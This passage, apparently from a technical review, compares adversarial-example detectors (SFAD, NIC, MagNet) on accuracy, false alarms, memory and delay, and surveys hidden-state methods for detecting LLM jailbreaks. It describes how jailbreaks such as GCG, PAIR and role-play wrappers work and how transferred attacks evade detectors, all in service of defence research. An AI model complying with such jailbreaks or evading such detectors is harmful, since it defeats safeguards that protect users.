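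| Blocks | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 | PGD, ε = 0.4 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 56.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 38.97 |
| None | 99.35 | 60.06 | 43.80 | 99.71 |
| Noise only | 99.20 | 59.33 | 42.61 | 99.66 |
| Resampling only | 99.09 | 53.73 | 40.97 | 99.60 |
| Bottleneck only | 98.09 | 66.18 | 46.11 | 98.36 |
| Auto-encoder only | 99.06 | 66.24 | 52.57 | 99.52 |
| All but resampling | 97.70 | 63.44 | 46.57 | 98.57 |
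| All but noise | 97.65 | 57.90 | 45.11 | 97.73 |
| All but bottleneck | 98.92 | 63.93 | 47.71 | 99.19 |
| All but auto-encoder | 98.43 | 61.39 | 43.39 | 98.79 |
| All four | 98.40 | 68.09 | 58.93 | 98.65 |

The full detector was about a point worse than the one with no blocks against PGD at 0.1 and Carlini-Wagner. The blocks helped only at the larger PGD budgets, adding 8 points at 0.2 and 15 points at 0.4. Even without them, the detector detected 44% of the strongest attacks, so it did not collapse as it had on CIFAR-10. Classifiers that take raw hidden-layer outputs as input evidently do not always make the same errors as the target model.

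In the column for the largest budget, the auto-encoder alone scored 52.6%. Adding any two of the other blocks lowered the score to between 45% and 48%, but adding all three raised it to 59%. It is hard to see how the blocks' functions could make every pair harmful and the full set helpful. Random variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, since each version is a separate set of networks with its own starting weights.

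If differences of 5 or 10 points can arise that way, the ablation gives strong evidence only for its largest effects. The losses of 45 and 50 points from removing the bottleneck and the auto-encoder on CIFAR-10 are probably real. The 10-point loss for resampling may not be, and the 21-point loss for noise falls in between. Removing the noise hurt performance at all five PGD budgets, but the same trained detector produced all five results, so they are not independent trials.

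### When noise makes detection worse

The high-confidence attack gave a different result for noise. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Aldahdooh and colleagues write it in their review, part of what the attacker minimises is

$$\max\Big( \max_{i \neq t} Z_i - Z_t,\; -\kappa \Big) ,$$

where $Z_t$ is the model's score for the class that the attacker wants. The term keeps falling until that class leads its nearest rival by $\kappa$, the confidence setting.

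In the original version of the SFAD paper, the full detector scored 56.02% against the high-confidence attack on CIFAR-10, and 63.09% without the noise block. The block therefore appeared to lower the score by about 7 points here, though it had appeared to help against PGD, which also tends to produce confident errors.

This difference is also small enough to be random variation. The revised paper reports 57.76% for the full detector, and its ablation omits the high-confidence attack. A separate comparison in the same revision, run with the group's benchmark software, reports 45.85% for the detector against an attack of the same name. The tests may have differed in their settings or in how successes were counted. But the two figures for the same detector are 12 points apart, so it is unsafe to conclude much from a difference of 7. Noise injection therefore has no demonstrated benefit against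 this attack.

### What the ablation leaves open

Four blocks can be combined in sixteen ways, and the ablation covers all but the six pairs. The pair of auto-encoder and bottleneck would be the most informative to test, because every version that did well against PGD on CIFAR-10 contained both. If that pair alone came close to 58% at a budget of 0.05, the noise and resampling would be largely unnecessary. If it stayed near the auto-encoder's 4%, the interaction would involve at least three blocks.

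Removing the auto-encoder or the bottleneck also makes the network smaller. With 512 input channels, the auto-encoder has about 3 million weights, assuming all its convolutions are 3×3, and the bottleneck has more than 4.7 million. The noise and resampling have no weights, so the two blocks that mattered most on CIFAR-10 are also the two that add trainable layers. Their benefit could therefore come from extra depth or capacity rather than compression. A fair test would replace each of them with ordinary convolutions of similar size and no narrow point.

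Something similar may be true of the noise. The noise block has its own branch, which adds channels to the bottleneck, and Aldahdooh and colleagues do not say whether they kept this branch when they removed the noise. If they removed both, the 21-point loss on CIFAR-10 reflects both changes. Setting the noise to zero but keeping the branch would separate the two effects, and switching the noise on and off at test time would answer the question about Keras. Each version would also need several training runs, to compare the differences between versions with the differences between runs.

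There is little evidence of how SFAD performs on larger images. The original paper included a subset of ImageNet with only 5,000 training images, a tenth of what CIFAR-10 provides. That is very little data for layer classifiers with millions of weights, so the results cannot show how SFAD would perform on ImageNet with adequate training. The revision drops ImageNet and evaluates SFAD only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

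The ablation also used only attacks computed on the target model itself, by an attacker who did not know about the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues separately tested the full detector on attacks computed on substitute models. For PGD on CIFAR-10, these were much harder to detect:

| PGD budget | Flagged, computed on target model | Flagged, computed on substitute A | Flagged, computed on substitute B |
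|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57.6% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.1 | 66.7% | 12.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.4 | 68.7% | 31.8% | 54.2% |

At a budget of 0.1, SFAD flagged transferred attacks at about the same rate as it was allowed to flag benign images. Nearly all the attacks it missed fooled the target model. An attacker without the target model's weights therefore did better against SFAD than one with them. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to PGD's strong transferability and to differences in the resulting features. One possible reason is that an alteration that works on several networks has to contain features that most networks associate with the wrong class. The layer classifiers would then recognise those features too and give the wrong class a high probability. If so, processing the hidden-layer outputs helps mainly against alterations that exploit one target model's particular weights.

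## Compressing the hidden states of language models to detect jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two types in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Wrapper attacks put a harmful request inside a template, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules. Re-writer attacks rephrase the request so that it sounds legitimate. The jailbreak method most similar to the image attacks is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

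An image attack alters a benign image within a perturbation budget, whereas a jailbreak starts from a request the model would refuse, and the attacker may change every word of it. The resulting prompt can be ordinary, well-written text, so its distance from benign data may not reveal the attack. A harmless prompt full of typos may also look very unusual.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states (hidden-layer outputs) for benign requests, openly malicious requests and jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, the jailbreaks' hidden states had shifted slightly towards those of the malicious requests but were still mixed in with the benign ones. They moved clearly into the malicious region only as the model wrote its answer, which happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

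### Tensor decomposition

A language model's hidden layer produces a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens gives 409,600 at each layer. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, compress them with tensor decomposition, which serves the same purpose as a narrow code. They stack one layer's outputs for many prompts into a three-dimensional block $X$ and approximate each entry as

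$$X_{ijk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_{ir}\, b_{jr}\, c_{kr} ,$$

where $i$ is the token position, $j$ the position in the list of numbers, and $k$ the prompt. Each of the $R$ components has one pattern over tokens, one pattern over the list, and a weight for every prompt. Suppose a component has the token pattern (1, 0) and the list pattern (2, 1). For a prompt with weight 3 it contributes (6, 3) at the first token and (0, 0) at the second. For a prompt with weight 0.5 it contributes (1, 0.5) and (0, 0). The detector keeps only the weights, so $R$ numbers describe each prompt, and a simple classifier learns to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts.

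The experiments used 240 prompts for GPT-J, a transformer with 28 layers, and 400 for Mamba-2, a 64-layer model that replaces attention with a recurrent step called a mixer. Kadali and Papalexakis tried four classifiers, training each on four fifths of the prompts and testing it on the rest, in rotation. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model and layer | Attention or mixer, random forest | Attention or mixer, linear SVM | Layer output, random forest | Layer output, linear SVM |
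|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 4 | 84.5 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| GPT-J, 26 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 27 | 90.1 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Mamba-2, 7 | 79.0 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| Mamba-2, 32 | 93.5 | 92.7 | 83.5 | 81.5 |
| Mamba-2, 62 | 80.2 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 88.2 |

The paper labels the scores F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but they are probably accuracy, because every Mamba-2 score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 400.

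Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that attention and mixer outputs are more informative than layer outputs. This holds for most early and middle layers but reverses near the end of both networks. With 240 prompts, a score of 94% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the ranking of the best layers is unreliable. They also computed the decomposition on all the prompts together, including those later used for testing, which a deployed detector could not do.

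Their follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), covers eight models and fixes $R$ at 20. The method now projects the hidden states of new prompts onto stored patterns, so these prompts no longer need to be part of the decomposition. It separated the two groups well in all eight models, often from early layers onwards. The jailbreaks were mostly role-plays and explicit instructions to ignore the rules. They included neither GCG nor PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works.

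This may explain why the separation looks much cleaner than in the work of Liu and colleagues. A role-play template has a recognisable style, so a classifier given only the words might also do well. Neither paper by Kadali and Papalexakis compares its results with those of such a classifier, or of one given the uncompressed hidden states. Their scores show that useful information remains after heavy compression, but not that compression improves detection.

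Kadali and Papalexakis also used the layer classifiers to interfere with the model. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training and skipped every layer at which the estimated probability of a jailbreak exceeded 0.7. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 benign prompts still got a proper answer. Skipping only the attention parts blocked 61. Garbled output counted as a blocked jailbreak, so the model did not necessarily refuse the prompts that were blocked.

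### Sparse auto-encoders

A sparse auto-encoder has a code much longer than its input. It turns a hidden state $h$ into a code $z$ and a reconstruction $\hat h$, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active code values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat h = D z, \qquad \| h - \hat h \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, one such auto-encoder expands 4,096 numbers to 65,536. The penalty keeps nearly all of the 65,536 at zero for any given token, so the bottleneck is the number of entries active at once. Researchers use these codes because a single entry, called a feature, often corresponds to a concept a person can recognise.

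Much of the 2026 work with sparse auto-encoders is on stopping jailbreaks rather than detecting them. Assogba and colleagues ran harmful requests alone and inside a wrapper, and compared the features on the tokens that the two versions share. They selected the features that changed consistently and shifted them back while the model generated its answer. They trained on 2,020 pairs from five wrapper attacks. Across four models and thirteen attacks, this balanced safety and usefulness better than a similar shift made directly in the hidden states, including on re-writer attacks absent from training. The main drawback of stronger settings was that the models became somewhat worse at following instructions.

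Because the decoder is linear, the intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector to the hidden state. The sparse code therefore helps by determining which vector to add. When Assogba and colleagues tried the same token matching without the auto-encoder, stronger shifts no longer improved safety.

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the hidden state with its reconstruction and let the model continue from there. Across six models, the median success rate of GCG fell from 55% to 19%. In Gemma-2 9B, attacks computed without the auto-encoder but tested with it succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21% of the time with 310. A long code can thus act as a bottleneck if few of its entries are active.

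The results for detection are negative. Rahman compared eight methods on six datasets and four models in the benchmark SAEGuardBench (*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*). Sparse features did worse on every model than linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the raw hidden state. Wider auto-encoders and nonlinear classifiers did not close the gap. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data, which is partly why they cut back their basic research on sparse auto-encoders.

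Rahman attributes the gap to the reconstruction objective. For example, if a hidden state has a squared length of 100 and the part that indicates harmful intent contributes 0.5, leaving that part out adds only 0.5 to the reconstruction error. Training therefore does little to preserve it, although a probe may depend on it entirely.

### Reconstruction error as a score

The part that the sparse code leaves out could itself be a warning sign, as in the layer-wise detectors for images. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the reconstruction error with a measure of how unusual the active features are:

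$$F(h) = \frac{\| h - Dz \|^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i} .$$

Here $s$ is the median error on the training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature with strength 2 that is active on 1% of examples adds 9.2 to the score. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, and one active on more than half lowers the score.

Suresh and colleagues tested the score on text with typing errors, using a small language model trained only on clean children's stories. When half the words had an error, the mean score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores still overlapped considerably with those of clean text. In a jailbreak detector, a high score for misspelt but harmless text would be a false alarm.

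Their jailbreak experiment used feature counts instead of the combined score. They ran 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and picked the 100 features most correlated with success. On average, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 of these features and failed ones activated 5.3. Some gap was to be expected given how they chose the features, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. The experiment did not compare jailbreaks with benign prompts, so it gives no false-positive rate.

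*Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) uses reconstruction error more directly. Its detector for harmful prompts, SafetyNet, combines the errors of an ordinary and a variational auto-encoder, both trained on benign attention patterns, with other measures of abnormality.

### Reading the hidden states directly

A detector can also classify the hidden states without processing them first. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that they already contain useful safety signals, which could reduce the need for separate guard models. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector that takes the hidden state of the last token at each layer and finds its nearest neighbours among about 65,000 labelled examples. The layer's score is the share of those neighbours that are malicious. The detector flags the input when the average score over a chosen range of layers reaches a threshold.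 For example, if four of five neighbours are malicious at one layer and two of five at another, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and their average is 0.6.

It covers text and images, and both jailbreaks and prompt injections (attempts to override an application's instructions). Azov and colleagues compared it with RCS-KCD, which also uses nearest neighbours but first passes the hidden states through a projection trained to separate safe from unsafe inputs. They also tested GPT-4.1-Mini, a commercial language model, as a judge. The table gives the percentages of attacks missed and of benign inputs flagged, with the protected model in brackets.

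| Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Benign text flagged | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE (Gemma-3) | 20 | 25 | 6 | 24 | 32 | 0 |
| SALLIE (Phi-3.5) | 39 | 32 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| RCS-KCD (Gemma-3) | 31 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 34 |
| RCS-KCD (Phi-3.5) | 17 | 0 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 23 | 0.2 |

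The learned projection has no clear advantage here. On Phi-3.5, it catches more text attacks than SALLIE but flags 32% of benign text. The average of its detection rate and the share of benign inputs it passes is 87.1%, compared with 87.5% for SALLIE. On Gemma-3, SALLIE is ahead by 85% to 80%. The projection's results also varied considerably between training runs.

SALLIE has an optional compression step that keeps only the directions along which the hidden states vary most. For text, the best setting on validation data used compression for all three main test models, keeping 64 of 2,560 dimensions for Gemma-3. For images, the best setting used no compression for any of the three. However, compressing to 64 dimensions for images on Gemma-3 performed nearly as well as no compression and cut the neighbour search from about a second to under 50 milliseconds.

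On Phi-3.5, SALLIE had more difficulty detecting attacks in text than in images. In plots of the hidden states, text attacks overlapped with benign text more than image attacks did with benign images, which may explain the difference. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of benign validation inputs, but the false alarm rate on the test data reached 6% for text and 11% for images.

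Liu and colleagues deal with the overlap by checking hidden states while the model writes its answer. Their method, TrajGuard, projects these states to fewer dimensions and scores how close they are to malicious requests relative to benign ones. If the score stays high for three tokens in a row, the protected model judges whether the text so far is safe. Across twelve attacks, TrajGuard stopped an average of 95% of jailbreak attempts, with a false-positive rate under 1.5%. The low false-positive rate is partly due to the model's safety judgment, which can overrule the hidden-state score.

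### Noise as a test for jailbreaks

Noise detectors for language models measure whether a small disturbance makes the model refuse. *Gradient Cuff* (2024) introduced an early one. Let $f(E)$ be the model's tendency not to refuse a prompt whose tokens have embeddings $E$, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. According to *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025), $f$ stays close to 1 around benign prompts but drops quickly around jailbreaks as the embeddings change. Gradient Cuff flags a prompt if $f$ is below 0.5, or if $f$ changes steeply under random disturbances.

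Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, search for a single disturbance that causes a refusal. If they find one within a fixed number of tries, they flag the prompt. Noise strengths that worked were scattered among strengths that did nothing, so gradually turning up the noise was inefficient. But about 90% of the successful disturbances in Llama 2 moved a token's embedding close to one of three entries in the vocabulary. The search therefore tries such directions before random ones.

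On three open models, the method caught 99% to 100% of successful GCG jailbreaks and 87% to 100% of those from PAIR. It caught only 52% to 68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that builds a collection of strategies. The false alarm rate was at most 2% on two sets of ordinary instructions.

Adding noise to the hidden states worked poorly. The noise had to be very strong, seldom caused a refusal, and was less effective in deeper layers. Lin and colleagues suggest that noise added early has more layers in which to grow. Their successful detector therefore disturbs the embeddings and uses the hidden layers only to amplify the effect.

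More tries catch more jailbreaks but raise the risk of false alarms. If each try independently makes the model refuse a jailbreak with probability 5% and a benign prompt with probability 0.1%, then 50 tries flag 92% of jailbreaks and 5% of benign prompts, and 300 tries flag 26% of benign prompts. The real false-positive rates in these tests were evidently lower, but ordinary instructions are an easy test. Harmless questions about weapons or drugs are closer to what the model refuses, so noise is more likely to make it refuse them.

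## Detection accuracy against false alarms, memory and time

The detection rates given so far come from studies with different target models, attack settings and thresholds, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a better detector. SFAD's developers wrote benchmark software that runs several detectors against the same attacks on the same classifiers. It provides the best available comparison of SFAD with its early rivals, although the developers were comparing their own detector with other people's. The benchmark includes only attacks by a zero-knowledge attacker.

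### The ranking depends on the attack

One of the strongest rivals was NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking), which Shiqing Ma and Yingqi Liu published in 2019. It uses one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around benign data rather than between two groups. At each layer of the target model, one machine checks whether the hidden-layer output looks normal, and another checks whether the class predictions derived from that layer and the next form a normal pair. A final machine combines all the results. The benchmark version compresses any layer with more than 5,000 values to its 5,000 main directions of variation.

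Aldahdooh and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10 in the SFAD paper. The figures are percentages of successful attacks detected, and the last column is for an attack that rotates and shifts the image.

| Detector | False-positive rate | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square Attack | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFAD | 10.90 | 80.14 | 41.20 | 87.68 | 89.57 | 93.91 | 92.90 |
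| NIC | 10.08 | 63.15 | 100.00 | 61.68 | 84.91 | 61.88 | 48.77 |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 10.01 | 30.23 | 18.23 | 44.15 | 30.20 | 52.86 | 56.20 |
| Feature squeezing | 5.07 | 32.50 | 4.20 | 56.18 | 39.18 | 17.82 | 22.46 |
| MagNet | 0.77 | 34.61 | 0.62 | 13.23 | 57.33 | 94.04 | 2.32 |

NIC detected every PGD input, while SFAD detected fewer than half. SFAD led NIC by 26 percentage points on Carlini-Wagner and was also well ahead on the two attacks that use no gradients. An operator would have to guess which attack to expect or run both detectors.

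The FGSM and PGD columns are averages over several perturbation budgets and can hide large differences between them. In the 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues, MagNet's 34.61% for FGSM is the average of 0.7% at a budget of 8/255, 3.1% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. In the same review, SFAD detected 10.95% of inputs from a PGD attack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. This is almost exactly its false-positive rate, so SFAD did no better than flagging images at random. NIC detected 97% of those inputs.

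The review also covers Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The PGD budgets here are 8/255 and 16/255.

| Detector | False-positive rate | PGD, 8 | PGD, 16 | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFAD | 16.38 | 7.62 | 5.91 | 68.13 | 72.32 | 75.69 |
| NIC | 10.09 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Feature squeezing | 5.33 | 9.74 | 1.99 | 24.78 | 36.96 | 25.72 |
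| MagNet | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 7.93 | 1.28 | 81.71 |

SFAD flagged PGD images less than half as often as unmodified images. Aldahdooh and colleagues had seen the same thing on CIFAR-10 after removing SFAD's processing blocks, but this test used the full detector.

NIC's Tiny-ImageNet results are hard to believe. It scored 100% on all 21 attacks, including very weak ones, but caught only 44% of the faintest FGSM inputs on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset. A detector can get such scores by picking up slight differences in how attacked and benign images were processed. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not comment on the result, so it is unclear whether this happened.

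For full-size ImageNet, the review relies on figures from other papers. NIC detected attacks well but flagged 14.6% of benign images when the target model was a ResNet-50. LID detected 82% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate of about 14.5%.

### Unequal false-positive rates

MagNet flagged 0.77% of benign CIFAR-10 images, while SFAD flagged 10.90%, about 14 times as many. Almost any detector catches more attacks when it is allowed to raise more false alarms, so the two rows of the table do not show which detector has the better score.

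A little arithmetic shows how much the comparison can settle. Suppose a detector catches a share $D$ of attacks at a false-positive rate $F$. It can reach a lower rate $F'$ by ignoring some of its alarms at random, and a higher rate $F''$ by adding random ones. This guarantees detection rates of at least

$$D\,\frac{F'}{F} \quad \text{at the lower rate}, \qquad D + (1-D)\,\frac{F''-F}{1-F} \quad \text{at the higher rate}.$$

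Moving the threshold would normally do better than this, so these are floors:

| Attack | SFAD at 10.90% | MagNet at 0.77% | SFAD at 0.77%, at least | MagNet at 10.90%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 41.2 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 87.7 | 13.2 | 6.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepFool | 89.6 | 57.3 | 6.3 | 61.7 |
| Square Attack | 93.9 | 94.0 | 6.6 | 94.6 |

At MagNet's false-positive rate of 0.77%, SFAD detects more PGD attacks than MagNet, even in the worst case for SFAD. MagNet detects Square Attack as well as SFAD does, with one-fourteenth as many false alarms. The published numbers are not enough to tell which detector is better against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. For Carlini-Wagner, SFAD's detection rate at the same 0.77% false-positive rate could be anywhere from 6% to 88%, a range that includes MagNet's 13%.

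Evidence on how SFAD performs at lower false-positive rates is limited to handwritten digits. When Aldahdooh and colleagues lowered the rate on these from 10% to 2%, detection of strong PGD attacks fell sharply, while detection of other attacks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

Some of the false-positive rates in the tables also missed their targets. The review aimed for 5% for MagNet on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the actual rates were 0.77% and 0.90%. MagNet's thresholds were therefore much stricter than planned, which lowered its detection rates. SFAD's rate on Tiny-ImageNet was 16.38%, well above its 10% target.

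### False alarms when attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a false-positive rate of 10% can make most alarms false. Suppose that 1,000 of a million inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 10% of benign inputs. It raises 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct, and a person checking them would look at an average of 112 inputs for each attack found.

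If $p$ is the share of inputs that are adversarial, the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F} .$$

The false-positive rate in this example would have to fall to 0.09%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be right. None of the five detectors in the CIFAR-10 table had a rate near that. MagNet's was the lowest, at 0.77%.

Published precision figures are usually far higher than a detector would achieve where attacks are rare, because the test sets contain about as many attacks as benign inputs. *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a precision of 89% for AEAE, a small detector tested on 100 benign CIFAR-10 images and attacked versions of them. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of 0.9%.

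On ImageNet, the reported precision figures imply a higher false-positive rate. The test used 50 benign images. For PGD, a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 78.13% imply 50 correct alarms and 14 false ones, so the detector flagged 28% of the benign images. The figures for Carlini-Wagner imply 23 false alarms, or 46%.

Yun and colleagues measured their detector, which combines Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing, at several thresholds. For FGSM with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results translate as follows into alarms per million inputs, again with 1,000 attacks:

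| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 577 | 9,990 | 5.5% | 91.75% |
| 5% | 86.8% | 868 | 49,950 | 1.7% | 88.53% |
| 10% | 95.4% | 954 | 99,900 | 0.9% | 84.61% |

The last column counts a benign input as correct if the system accepts it and classifies it correctly, and an adversarial input as correct if the system flags it or classifies it correctly. Without a detector, the figure would be 92.42%, higher than any of the three rows. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector improves overall accuracy only when more than about 1.6% of inputs are adversarial. At 5% the break-even point is 5.7%, and at 10% it is 9.9%.

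Yun and colleagues propose choosing the threshold using a guaranteed lower bound on this accuracy. If at most 1% of inputs are adversarial, their method selects the threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. The method uses the bound to compare thresholds with each other but not with having no detector, which would be slightly more accurate when 1% of inputs are adversarial (91.8% against 91.6%).

The detector can still be useful, because the accuracy figure treats a rejected benign image and a successful attack as equally bad. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the break-even point for the 1% threshold drops from 1.6% of inputs to about 0.016%. Whether a detector is worth having therefore depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each do, which a benchmark cannot determine.

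### Parameters and memory

The 3×3 convolution in SFAD's bottleneck block takes 1,024 channels to 512, so its number of weights is

$$3 \times 3 \times 1{,}024 \times 512 = 4{,}718{,}592 .$$

Each of the three layer classifiers has one such block, so these convolutions alone have 14.2 million weights. That is about four times as many as in the whole CIFAR-10 classifier that SFAD protects, which has about 3.4 million, judging by its published layer sizes. SFAD's auto-encoders and other layers add more. Aldahdooh and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers take up storage, which they call "a little price", but they do not give a parameter count.

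Computation grows less than memory because deep layers have small feature maps. The convolution takes about 19 million multiplications on a 2-by-2 map, while one pass through the target model takes about 170 million. Most of those are in the early layers, which have large maps and few weights.

Yun and colleagues counted the computing resources used by four detectors that protect a ResNet-110 with 1.73 million parameters. LNG compares an input with a graph of stored examples, and Mao and colleagues' detector uses a separate model to check images and reverse attacks on them.

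| Detector | Operations (billions) | Added parameters (millions) | Relative to target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and Logit-layer Testing | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.49 times |
| LNG | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.81 times |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.91 times |
| Mao and colleagues | 5.25 | 38.12 | 22.02 times |

Yun and colleagues' detector adds by far the fewest parameters, but LNG needs fewer operations. Yun and colleagues' detector has about an eighth of BEYOND's parameters but still needs two thirds of its computation. BEYOND looks especially large in the last column because the target model, ResNet-110, is so small. BEYOND's external network does not grow with the target model, so with RepVGG, a classifier with 8 million parameters, it would add 2.6 times the target's size instead of 12 times.

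Shrinking the recovery networks reduces detection accuracy more for some target models than for others. Yun and colleagues tried different sizes when using Recovery Testing to detect PGD on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-110, cutting the overhead from 2.98 times the target model to 0.04 times lowered the AUROC only from 99.8% to 99.6%. For MobileNet, which has 0.8 million parameters, cutting it from 1.89 times to 0.07 times lowered the AUROC from 97.4% to 87.7%. These tests covered only PGD, and Recovery Testing's results on Square Attack had been much more sensitive to the networks' size.

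Detectors that look up neighbours also need memory for their reference examples. Storing 40,000 examples with 1,024 numbers each takes 41 million numbers. Yun and colleagues add that a full table of links between those examples would take another 1.6 billion, which brings the total to 948 times the size of the ResNet-110. A practical system would store links only to each example's few nearest neighbours, so the larger figure better describes a careless design than a realistic one.

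AEAE, at the other extreme, uses one auto-encoder with three convolutional layers, trained on benign images. Like MagNet, it measures both the reconstruction error and the change in the target model's prediction when the reconstruction replaces the image. An isolation forest fitted to 400 benign images then flags unusual pairs of values. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the reconstruction error exposed PGD attacks, which make relatively large changes to the image, and the change in prediction exposed most of the fainter Carlini-Wagner attacks.

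Liu and colleagues report that the auto-encoder has 40,451 parameters. This matches the layer sizes of their ImageNet version, while the CIFAR-10 version comes to only 11,011. Both have far fewer parameters than SFAD, which has millions. The whole detector takes up 503 KB.

AEAE's accuracy is less certain than its size. Liu and colleagues report 100% detection for FGSM, BIM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and between 81% and 86% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, at a 10% false-positive rate. They rank AEAE above NIC, MagNet and others, but the scores for the other detectors are identical to those in the 2021 review, which used another target model, so the detectors were not all tested on the same classifier or images. With 100 benign images, a measured false-positive rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%.

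### Delay

Aldahdooh and colleagues say that SFAD adds no delay because it runs in parallel with the target model, but they give no timings. The order of computation suggests some delay is unavoidable.

A layer classifier cannot start until the target model has produced the output it reads. Let $t_j$ be the moment when output $z_j$ is ready, $c_j$ the time that its layer classifier takes, $c$ the time for the combining classifier, and $T$ the moment when the target model finishes. The added delay is

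$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_j\,(t_j + c_j) + c - T\Big) .$$

Once the target model has computed its last hidden layer, only its output layer remains, which takes about 5,000 multiplications. SFAD still has to run a layer classifier, which contains an auto-encoder and a bottleneck block, and then the combining classifier. Suppose the target model takes 10 milliseconds and its last hidden output is ready after 9.9. If a layer classifier takes 3 milliseconds and the combining classifier takes 0.2, SFAD's decision arrives at 13.1 milliseconds, 3.1 milliseconds after the target model's output. This assumes enough spare hardware to run the three layer classifiers in parallel. If one processor has to run everything in sequence, the total is 19.2 milliseconds.

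A system can avoid the detector's delay only by acting on the prediction before the detector has finished. That may be acceptable for sorting photos, where the system can remove a label later, but not for braking a car.

In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues estimate the delay of eight detectors, rating each with one to three stars. They give NIC three stars because it has to wait for the checks at every layer and then combine them. They give SFAD one star. It also has to wait for several classifiers and combine their outputs, but it has fewer classifiers than NIC has checks. The review quotes one measured figure, from the NIC paper, in which NIC added up to 28% to the running time of a ResNet-50.

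Detectors that rerun the target model can use little extra memory but a lot of computation. The log-odds test of Roth and colleagues needs hardly any new parameters, but it runs the model on 256 noisy copies of the input for each noise setting. On the small classifier that SFAD protects, that would take about 44 billion multiplications per setting. A graphics processor can run many copies at once, so the test may take much less time than 256 passes run one after another, but the energy and hardware still cost money.

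AEAE runs the target model twice, once on the image and once on its reconstruction. It took 0.197 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. The auto-encoder and the predictions took almost all of that time, and the isolation forest took 0.0003 seconds. This rate of about five images a second is slow for 32-by-32-pixel images and would be far too slow for video. Liu and colleagues do not report how long the target model takes alone, so the detector's share of the time is unknown.

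Yun and colleagues report computation in operations instead of seconds. Part of their detector could run at the same time as the target model, since the transformed images for Logit-layer Testing are available from the start. Recovery Testing starts from the last hidden layer, so it can't begin until the target model has almost finished.

### Why a calibrated threshold works

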